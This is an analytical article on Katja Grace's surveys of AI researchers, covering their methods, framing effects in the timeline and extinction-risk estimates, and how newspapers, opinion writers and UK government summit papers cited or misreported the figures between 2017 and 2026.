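# How Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers have been used by the press, governments and public debate

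## The surveys and what they measured

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys asking AI researchers when machines will be able to do what people do, and what the consequences might be. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Time's *Katja Grace* describes her as co-founder and lead researcher of AI Impacts, the research organisation that runs the surveys. The questions have stayed almost identical, so readers can see how opinions have changed. Journalists, the UK government and international bodies have all quoted the answers.

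### The four rounds

Grace's team recruits people who have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences. For the 2016 survey, it invited researchers who had published at two of them, NeurIPS and ICML. The results were already drawing attention in 2017, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published them in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* A somewhat higher share of invited researchers took the 2016 survey than the 2023 one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a post on methodology that Grace wrote in October 2025.

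The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August and went to researchers from the same two conferences. Of those invited, 738 (17%) took part and 536 finished. AI Impacts published the results on its website that year.

For the 2023 survey, which ran from 5 to 24 October, the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. Of the roughly 20,000 researchers it contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded, and this time 95% of them finished the survey. It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, though the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has since drawn on answers from more than 4,000. The wider pool does not seem to have spoiled the comparison with 2022, because the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions that closely matched those of the full sample.

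*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presented the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024. The peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared under the same title in October 2025 and also covers the 2022 survey. For the 21 months in between, people citing the 2023 survey had only the preprint and AI Impacts' own summaries. A few numbers differ between versions. For example, AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's headline date as 2059, but it became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning, so a writer who gives 2059 has not necessarily made a mistake.

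The team recruited researchers in a similar way for each survey. In 2023 it wrote to each researcher individually, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", sent reminders and paid respondents $50. It did this to limit non-response bias, which distorts results when people who respond hold different views from those who do not. Critics have doubted that it succeeded.

### Who answered which question

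Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. To ask more questions without making the survey longer, AI Impacts sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. A random subset should have the same mix of opinions as the full group, but with more noise. AI Impacts also wrote several versions of some questions and gave each person one at random. Comparing the versions shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

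The 2023 survey asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in three versions, each put to a different group. The version about future AI advances in general got 1,321 answers, one that added "within the next 100 years" got 655, and one about human inability to control advanced AI systems got 661. Together, the three groups make up 2,637 people, or 95% of the 2,778 who took part, so the 655 answers to one version don't mean that three quarters of the sample skipped the question.

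All respondents were also supposed to get a more general question, which asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 97% answered it.

In 2022, only 149 and 162 people answered the two extinction-type versions then in use, and 559 of the 738 respondents answered the general question. The claim that nearly everyone answered some version is therefore true of the 2023 survey but not of the 2022 one.

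### 2047 or 2116

The dates that people quote most easily from these surveys are calculated from respondents' answers. For a given milestone, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to those three points to estimate that person's probability for every other year, then averages everyone's curves. The "50% date" is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which is not quite the same as the year by which half of researchers expect the milestone to be reached. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

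In 2023 this procedure gave a 50% date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, although the two sound like the same event. The survey used the first term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated, again by machines that do the work better and more cheaply.

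Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Occupations are presumably made up of tasks, so it is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to automate once machines can do every task. Earlier rounds had a similar gap, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. The gap is much smaller for the dates by which respondents saw a 10% chance of each milestone, which in 2023 were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

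Random assignment decided who got which question (1,714 people answered on tasks and 774 on occupations), so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups. It must have something to do with the questions. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for it, and treat it as a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording rather than substance, insofar as the two terms really mean the same thing. They offer some candidates:

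- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters.
- The question about occupations came after several others on particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and whichever job the respondent thought would be among the last to go. Thinking through hard cases may push dates back.
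- People may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may slip into thinking about when employers would actually adopt the machines. Grace and colleagues raised this possibility in the preprint, based on their experience of testing the questions.

The answers don't show which of these is right. The team also asked people how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection (half were longer and half shorter) reached human level in 19 years. That is closer to the 24 years people gave for high-level machine intelligence when asked directly than to the 93 they gave for full automation of labour. But it is weak support for the earlier date, because the projection is about single areas of AI and ignores any acceleration.

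The 2047 figure also depends on a less obvious framing effect. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the years, while the others were given fixed years and estimated the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away among those who estimated years and 34 years away among those who estimated probabilities. The team doesn't know which method is more accurate and weights them equally.

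For these reasons, any one date is rather uncertain. The change between 2022 and 2023 seems more reliable, since the questions were the same in both years. The date for high-level machine intelligence came forward by 13 years and the date for full automation of labour by 48. Even the method that gave later dates in 2023 produced an earlier answer than the combined forecast of 2022. AI Impacts put this change first in its January 2024 summary for general readers, and noted that the two questions "got very different answers".

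### The other findings

Several results have run through all three published rounds:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% date, high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% date, full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an "extremely good" long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
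| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

**Near-term milestones.** The 2023 survey asked about 39 specific tasks, with each respondent taking four. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in less than a year. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI system could build a payment processing site from scratch, fine-tune a language model on its own, and write a song that passes for a new one by a popular musician. According to the journal article, all but six of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. (The preprint has "all but four" but then lists six.) The tasks expected to take longer included wiring a new house, at 17 years, and solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, at 27.

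These forecasts date from October 2023. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' predictions against 18 months of recent progress and found that AI experts in general had expected too little progress. The task forecasts have also shifted in both directions between surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year. Of the 18 tasks that go back to 2016, 15 had forecasts that moved later.

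**Safety research.** Respondents rated how much society should prioritise research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, relative to how much it does now. The share answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, so nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT's release. The present level they were comparing against differed in each round, and their answers give little indication of how much they would consider enough.

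The researchers disagreed about the best pace for AI progress. When asked in 2023 which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". In total, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster, so quoting only the first figure omits the larger group.

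**Misinformation and other harms.** The team asked how much concern each of eleven worrying scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The largest share of respondents, 86%, thought the spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. This was followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%), and worsening economic inequality (71%). Respondents could rate a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it disastrous, and the data don't show which. In another part of the survey, by contrast, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks stem "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

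**Very good and very bad outcomes.** In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The median was 5% or 10% on the general question about extremely bad outcomes and the three questions about human extinction or disempowerment. The 10% was for extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI systems, even though this can't logically be more likely than AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way. The means are less stable than the medians. For extremely bad outcomes, the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%.

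### The 2024 survey

The results of the fourth round, the 2024 survey, do not appear to have been published. In the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for something newer than the 2023 figures, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. Three months later she wrote in the FAQ that they were "coming soon!" and that she wanted to clear up misconceptions about the method first. The FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in January 2026, and by the middle of that year a reader had followed up on the promise in a comment beneath it.

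As of early December 2026, no results have appeared. According to the FAQ, invitations went to tens of thousands of people, and four respondents mentioned Grace by name in their written comments. Other writers have had to keep using the older figures. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the forecasting field from April 2026, takes its date of 2047 from the 2023 survey, which was then two and a half years old.

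## How the press and public writers used the results

*Media*, a page on Grace's website, lists coverage of her work by survey, and the titles for the later survey focus more on extinction. None of the 27 titles under the 2016 survey mentions it, though a Finnish headline about a godlike "Homo Deus" displacing today's humans comes close. Six of the nine under the 2023 survey mention AI making people extinct or wiping out humanity. The 2016 survey had already found a median probability of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, so reporters could have written that story in 2017. Grace selected the articles herself, so the list is more useful for finding coverage than for judging what was typical.

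### 2017: dates for jobs

Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, recorded 137 news stories about *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, and ranked it the 16th most discussed paper of 2017, according to Grace. The Centre for the Governance of AI gives the same rank on its page for the paper. These figures measure only attention, not whether the stories reported the results correctly.

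In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Grace and four co-authors gave two main forecasts: a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks in 45 years, and a 50% chance of automating all human jobs in 120 years. They also listed dates for particular activities, such as driving a truck (by 2027), working in retail (by 2031) and working as a surgeon (by 2053), without probabilities, so some of the loose wording that followed began with the researchers.

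New Scientist and Newsweek both put the 45-year forecast in their headlines and rounded it to 2060. Newsweek's read "Artificial Intelligence Will Best Humans At Everything By 2060, Experts Say", and New Scientist's was nearly the same. Both left out the 50% probability, which turned even odds into a firm prediction. Canada's CTV News kept "50/50 chance" in its headline. Tech Republic also kept the 50%, but gave 45 years as the time until AI outperforms humans "in every job", mistakenly using the forecast for tasks to answer the question about occupations.

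Business Insider's story, which the World Economic Forum reposted as *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017), gave 2051 as the year machines would outperform humans at all tasks and 2136 as the year all jobs would be automated, again without probabilities. The 2051 date looks like a mistake, since the survey's figure of 45 years from 2016 gives 2061.

In the BBC article *How long will it take for your job to be automated?* (2017), Richard Gray used the later date. He reported even odds that machines could do every human job within 120 years, and called it "good news" that many people would probably be safe for some time. A month later another World Economic Forum article, *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017), used the answers of the same 352 researchers but described the moment as "sooner than you might expect". Grace's own reaction was closer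 to Gray's. She told him that the "overall lateness of the predictions" was one of the biggest surprises, because recent progress and a sample made up only of machine learning researchers had led her to expect earlier dates.

Gray's article also includes more doubt about the forecasts than the headlines do. Jeremy Wyatt, a roboticist at the University of Birmingham, told him he was sceptical of some of the predicted dates for physical work, because doing a job in a laboratory is much easier than doing it reliably outside one. Grace added that some roles, such as church minister, might stay human because people want them to.

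Other coverage confused what machines could do with what employers would have adopted. ZDNet reported in a headline that truck drivers would be "out of jobs by 2027" and surgeons by 2053. But the survey's dates are for feasibility, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the instruction to respondents as "Think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that could drive a truck in 2027 would not put every driver out of work that year, because employers would first have to buy it and regulators would have to allow it. Most of the 2017 coverage on Grace's list is about machines overtaking people at work, so this is probably the most consequential misunderstanding among readers of the headlines.

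### 2023: the risk figures in opinion writing

AI Impacts released the results of the 2022 survey in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The wider public noticed them in spring 2023. Of the 16 items Grace lists for this survey, 15 are from 2023, and five of those appeared in the New York Times.

The best-known press use of the survey is probably Ezra Klein's column of 12 March, *This Changes Everything*. Klein (2023) argued that AI was improving too fast for society to adjust at its usual pace, and compared the moment to the weeks before the first Covid lockdowns. After describing the AI developers he had met in the San Francisco Bay Area, he quoted in full the survey's question about extinction or disempowerment resulting from "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems", and reported that the median reply was 10%.

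Klein quoted both the question and the answer correctly. He is unusual in printing the wording, so readers can see that the question covers more than extinction. He left out that the survey asked about extinction or disempowerment in more than one way. When announcing the results, Grace (2022) pointed out that this 10% was "weirdly more" than the 5% for AI in general, perhaps because different people got the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. At most 162 of the 738 respondents answered the version Klein used.

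Klein wrote that he found the figure hard to fathom, and asked readers whether they would work on a technology that they thought "had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity". His wording omits disempowerment, which the survey question also covered. He said he often asked developers why they carried on and that, when pressed, many said they felt a responsibility to usher this new form of intelligence into the world. He considered whether they were simply "nuts", having lost perspective as cryptocurrency enthusiasts had, but rejected this explanation because AI systems could already do so much.

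This argument can hold even if 10% is an inaccurate forecast, as long as the people who gave the number meant it. Its weaker point is that the survey went to authors at two machine learning conferences, whatever they worked on, while Klein was writing about the people building the most powerful systems. Some people belong to both groups, but Klein doesn't indicate how many.

Klein ends the column by saying that humanity must either adapt much faster or make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow the technology down. Just before this, he quotes Katja Grace, "an A.I. safety researcher", mocking the view that coordinating a slowdown is unrealistic. In her parody, people may be arrogant enough to think they can build a god-machine, but they aren't delusional enough to think they can get others to slow down. The line comes from *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which argues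 that not building dangerous machines deserves at least as much thought as building safe ones. Klein doesn't mention in the text of the column that Grace also led the survey he cited earlier, so readers could easily think the figure and the quotation came from two independent sources.

Twelve days later the same newspaper ran *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay by the historian Yuval Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). The three writers began by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone. They then wrote that half of the over 700 researchers questioned in a 2022 survey gave a 10% or greater chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI systems.

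They kept the disempowerment wording, but their account differs from the survey in three other ways:

- They gave the size of the whole sample, over 700, for a question that a small fraction of it answered.
- "Half" at 10% or more matches the median for the version about losing control of AI, but they described the risk as coming from future AI systems in general, for which the median was 5%.
- They described the respondents as top academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts had selected people by where they published, and not by employer.

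The last change is what makes the aeroplane comparison work, because it turns authors in a research field into the engineers of one particular plane. The comparison also asks more of the number than Klein's question did. Harari and colleagues argued that AI companies should face something like the safety checks that drug companies face, and that society should move at whatever speed lets it get this right. For that, it matters whether the risk is real and roughly that large. Aircraft engineers can draw on test results and crash records, whereas the survey's respondents were guessing about machines that nobody had built. (One can of course want safety checks for AI without relying on the survey, and much of the essay is about language and manipulation instead.)

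In April, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, used an asteroid rather than an aeroplane as his analogy in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an article for TIME. He cited the survey as showing that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more (Tegmark, 2023). The article omits disempowerment, loss of control and the number of people who answered. Further down, it refers more broadly to "half of all AI researchers". Grace and her critics have since disputed whether anyone can generalise from the respondents like this.

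Tegmark wanted to attack complacency, so he answered common responses to the danger, such as "There is no asteroid" and "It won't hit us for a long time". To the second, he replied that superintelligence was a more short-term issue than climate change or most people's retirement planning, and cited a prediction market and recent remarks by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He used the survey for the size of the risk but didn't mention that its 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2059. His sources for timing may well have been better, but readers saw only the part of the survey that supported the article.

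Other outlets then repeated the figure from these essays rather than from the survey itself. In South Africa, Stuff (2023) repeated the "half of those surveyed" sentence along with the aeroplane comparison, and Futurism quoted Tegmark's sentence about half of AI researchers.

*The case for slowing down AI*, Sigal Samuel's March article in Vox (Samuel, 2023), is the closest of this group to the survey's own terms. It reported that nearly half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the impact of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The exact share was 48%, on the survey's general question about long-run effects. Samuel described the possibility as "speculative, but not out of the question".

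Samuel used the statistic only to show that experts take the risk seriously. She spent most of the article on three objections to slowing down AI: that progress is inevitable, that China would win, and that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. Grace appears again in this part, arguing for slowing down. She points to technologies that people have held back, such as human cloning, and says that winning a race without safety is worse than losing it to a safer opponent. Samuel identified Grace as lead researcher at AI Impacts but didn't say that AI Impacts had run the survey.

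Neither Klein nor Samuel claimed that the respondents wanted AI progress to slow down, though a reader could easily infer it. The 2023 survey did include a question about pace, and slightly more researchers preferred faster progress than slower.

Writers also combined different survey questions. In his January 2024 cover story for Jacobin, Lovely wrote that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or [a] similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (*My Cover Story in Jacobin*). He seems to have paired the 48% from the general question with the wording of the narrower ones. The two results were close enough that this hardly changes the meaning, but far more people answered the general question.

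### January 2024: one paper, several stories

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, when the preprint on the 2023 survey came out, the headlines all focused on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That was the most common story, but Catacora (2024) treated the paper as a story about work in *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs*, published on the workplace news site AllWork. Jeremy Hsu also covered the paper for New Scientist, Taryn Plumb for VentureBeat, Kelsey Piper for Vox, and Beatrice Nolan for Business Insider, in *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024).

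| Outlet | Main figure | What the writer used it to argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Scientist | "a 5% chance" of extinction | Researchers see a real risk, though such forecasts have a poor record |
| Business Insider | "only a 5% chance" of extinction | Most researchers think catastrophe unlikely |
| VentureBeat | 50% chance of machines beating people at all tasks by 2047 | Progress is surprising even the experts |
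| AllWork | 50% chance of all jobs being automatable by 2116 | Full automation is closer than researchers used to think |
| Vox | None in the headline | Experts are "torn" about what they have created |

The 5% is the median, or middle, of a wide spread of answers, but "There's a 5% chance, say scientists" makes it sound like a figure they had agreed on. In the part of Hsu's article that OODA Loop reprinted, Grace puts more weight on how many researchers see the risk as more than tiny, which she finds "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". Hsu also quoted Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, who said that expert surveys on AI "don't have a good track record".

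Nolan quoted part of the same remark by Grace, but in an article with the opposite emphasis. Nolan reassured readers that researchers recognise the possibility of existential threats but don't think they are very likely. This is a fair description of the median answer, and "only" is Nolan's own judgement. But she wrote that almost 58% of researchers considered the threat to be around 5%, when 58% had put it at 5% *or higher*. Semafor made the same mistake, while the Washington Examiner included "or greater" in its headline, *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. The error matters because some of those researchers gave much higher figures. As Plumb reported, one in ten participants gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes in the range of human extinction.

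IT Brew (2024) asked, "is 5% good or bad?" Survey respondents estimated how likely the outcome was, which can't establish whether that likelihood is acceptable.

Several smaller errors affected the same few numbers:

- The Independent, in *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*, reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. The 48% was a share of the optimists, those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and they had given *at least* 5%.
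- Gizmodo, in *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, described a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. The question about losing control was the one with a median of 10%. The article did keep the researchers' warning that such predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".
- IFLScience gave the ranges for each version of the question but called the median a mean.

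Plumb's article for VentureBeat is the fullest of these. She led with the 2047 date and kept the condition that science continues undisrupted. She also gave the 2116 date for occupations, which her headline left out, and reported the effect of question wording and the researchers' admission that the participants have no "unusual skill at forecasting in general". Her summary of the risk is less careful, because she says near the top that respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disempowerment and even extinction, and makes clear only much later that roughly half of them did.

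Catacora started from the date that Plumb played down. Both headlines are correct, but their dates are 69 years apart because one is about occupations and the other is about tasks. Someone who saw only one headline would have a very different idea of what AI researchers expect from someone who saw only the other.

Piper's headline, *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created*, contains no forecast but is arguably the best short description of the results, given how far respondents differed over both the likely outcome and the best pace of progress. TIME (2024) also stressed the wide range of views when it profiled Grace that September, and correctly reported that a majority had given *at least* a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe outcomes.

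### 2025 and 2026

Writers still cited the surveys in 2025, but increasingly to describe past attitudes to AI. In August, Wallace-Wells (2025) opened *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, a New York Times newsletter, with Grace's finding that one-third to one-half of top AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. This is a good summary of the 2023 results, in which the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question. He used the finding to recall the anxiety of 2023, in a piece arguing that AI may change the world but probably won't remake it.

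When the journal version appeared that October, PYMNTS reported the results as news in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, although the answers were two years old. PYMNTS described human-level AI in a subheading as arriving "decades earlier than expected", but the forecast had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

By this time reporters could also use another large survey, a University College London poll of 4,260 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) led its coverage with the more cheerful finding that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks than benefits. It noted that the answers dated from the previous summer, before reasoning models came out, and the PYMNTS story should have included a similar warning.

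People warning about extinction have kept using the older figures the longest. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the subject, opens with the 2022 survey, in which 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and quotes the question accurately. In the 2023 survey, which had a much larger sample, 38% gave at least 10% on the same question. The page then gives the personal estimates of well-known scientists, beginning with Hinton.

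Much of the press had also turned to the opinions of individual experts. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, October 2025) began with Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, then presented the opinions of five experts. Lovely, who had used the survey in Jacobin, based a later article for MIT Technology Review on interviews with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, as he explained in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

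In September 2026 the extinction argument reached a far larger audience than any of the surveys had. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios's main article on the dispute, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, set these statements beside estimates from Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but cited no survey.

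Axios also returned to the aeroplane analogy, this time asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. In the 2023 version, the warning came from half the engineers. The change fits, since Hubinger is much closer to being the engineer of a particular plane than the average conference author is. But his estimate isn't typical of the field, at least as of Grace's last published results. The only version of the extinction question with a deadline asked about the next 100 years, rather than Hubinger's ten, and the median answer was 5%.

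Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed more individuals' views on the odds of doom, from Roman Yampolskiy, who puts them at 99.99%, to Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Such a list shows that prominent people disagree, but it can't show where most researchers stand, because people are included for being famous or for having a striking number. The article also included Hinton's comment to CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", a caveat that applies to the surveys as well.

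It is less clear why the surveys dropped out of these stories. The newest published answers were almost three years old, which may be reason enough, and the news was about what particular people had said. Relying on individuals also changed what people argued about. Critics of the surveys had mostly objected to the sample and the questions, while Fortune (2026) described an argument over whether Coxon was credible and why he had given so few details.

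## How governments and international bodies cited the surveys

The UK government published two background papers before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Both papers cite Grace's surveys for estimates of when AI might match people. Neither repeats the 2022 survey's figures on extinction, although by then newspaper readers knew the survey mainly for those figures.

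The UK government published the main paper, *Frontier AI*, on 25 October 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote it to inform discussions at the summit. It used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The Government Office for Science wrote the second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*.

Both papers carry a notice that they are not government policy, so it would be wrong to report a survey figure in them as the British government's view. The main paper does attribute one belief to the government, that "more research into AI risk is needed". It also doesn't represent the views of the eight outside experts who commented on it, among them Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

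### A one-in-ten chance by 2035

The full text of the UK government's *Frontier AI* cites the surveys when discussing AI agents that could beat human experts at most economically valuable tasks. It notes that several leading companies are trying to build such systems and think they may succeed this decade. In the surveys it cites, the median machine learning researcher put the odds of machines reaching human level by 2035 at more than one in ten, though it says the surveys "have been critiqued". It adds that forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research effort sometimes lead to a similar conclusion.

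Most press coverage of timing had used the 50% dates. A 10% date suits a paper about risk better, because a government deciding whether to prepare needs to know how early something might happen. It also avoids much of the confusion between tasks and occupations, because the 10% dates in the 2023 survey (2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations) are much closer together than the 50% dates. The choice of question still matters a little, since a 10% chance by 2035 fits the answers about tasks but is slightly too early for those about occupations.

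The surveys' definition is also stricter than the department's, since high-level machine intelligence must cover every task, while the department's agents only have to be better than people at most of the valuable ones. Respondents who took the surveys' definition literally would presumably expect the department's agents to arrive before high-level machine intelligence.

It is harder to check where the figure came from. In note 100, the department names three surveys but doesn't show how it got from their results to 2035:

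| Survey | Respondents, as the department gives them | Response rate, as the department gives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 2016 survey (Grace and colleagues, published 2018) | 406 | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, published 2022 | 296 | 20% |
| The 2022 survey (AI Impacts) | 734 | 17% |

Two of the three surveys are Grace's. Baobao Zhang, who led the third, also co-wrote the paper on the 2016 survey, so agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate teams would be. The department's respondent numbers differ slightly from those in other accounts: AI Impacts gives 738 for the 2022 survey, and press coverage in 2017 gave 352 for the 2016 one. The department doesn't explain the differences.

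The note includes more about method than most newspapers printed. The department reports that critics had objected to the 2022 survey, partly because of its low response rate. It says the other two research teams had looked for response bias and found no significant evidence of it, though bias from unmeasured variables remained possible. Response rates of 17% and 20% are too close to make one survey much weaker than the others. The check for bias distinguishes the surveys better, and the department mentions no such check for the 2022 survey. The note doesn't name the critics, though the annex cites a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

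The department then gave the opposing view, that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years, and do not agree that it is a concern. Note 102 cites two sources for this: a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, and an article by Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that human-level AI is near.

Grace's surveys also support the first half of the claim, although the word "other" makes it sound like a disagreement between two camps. The 2016 and 2022 surveys both gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2060, which was far more than twenty years away. A researcher can give it a 15% chance by 2035 and still not expect it by then. The second half of the claim fits less well with the 2022 survey, in which most respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more.

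Elsewhere in the paper, the department used the 2016 survey to test how well experts predict. It wrote that recent progress had "greatly surpassed expert predictions in many domains, while underperforming in other areas". In note 68, it cited a 2023 piece in which Levermore scored the 2016 survey's forecasts against what had happened since, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra on how language models had surprised people. The department didn't connect these errors to the 2035 figure, but they are relevant to it, because researchers who misjudged the milestones that have come due may also be misjudging the later ones. Since the errors ran in both directions, it isn't clear how to adjust the date.

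The 2023 survey, which produced much earlier dates, closed on 24 October, the day before the paper came out and too late for the paper to include its results. The government's web page for the paper gives 28 April 2025 as its latest update, so readers could easily think the figures are newer than they are. The only change listed is the addition of a report on scenarios.

### What the department cited for its other claims

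The department could have used the surveys in several other places. Here is what it cited instead, beside what Grace's team had already found in 2022:

| Subject | What the department cited | What the 2022 survey had found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and a public statement on extinction | Median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control |
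| Doubts about that risk | An article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | About half of respondents put extremely bad outcomes below 10% |
| Disruption of jobs | Work by economists and a Goldman Sachs report | 50% date of 2164 for full automation of labour |
| The need for more research into AI risk | No survey | 68% wanted safety research to have a higher priority |

In its paper, the UK government says many experts are concerned that loss of control is "a real possibility" and could be permanent and catastrophic. It supports this in note 249 by naming Hinton and Bengio and quoting the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and more than 100 AI professors.

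The signed statement is good evidence that eminent people are worried, but it can't show how common the worry is, because people who disagree don't sign, while a survey can at least count them. The 2022 survey would also have been better evidence than a single article for the department's nearby claim that many experts think the likelihood is very low.

The department didn't explain why it left the survey out here. Doubts about the response rate can't be the whole reason, since the department had used the same survey for a date. The small number of people who answered the question about losing control may have mattered, but that is a guess.

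The part of the paper on jobs is about which sectors AI might disrupt and how workers might move between jobs, so a date in the 22nd century would have added little. It is more surprising that the paper also leaves out the finding on safety research, which is the survey result closest to its own conclusion.

### Annex A and its range of dates

The Government Office for Science, which consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, was more sceptical about forecasting. In paragraph 20 of the UK government's annex, it calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often under- or overestimates technological progress. Such forecasts may not account for regulation, public acceptance or what people could achieve by combining several AI systems.

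In paragraph 21, the Office cites six surveys on when AI will reach particular capabilities, including Grace's from 2016 and 2022. Researchers have run such surveys since the early 1970s. The Office warns that they are difficult to compare because their questions and definitions differ, and that they can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias.

The Office doesn't say which survey has which fault. Its only source for the warning is Mitchell's fact-check of a claim drawn from the 2022 survey. That survey wasn't small overall, though its extinction-type questions had a small sample. Selection bias is possible in any survey that most invitees don't answer.

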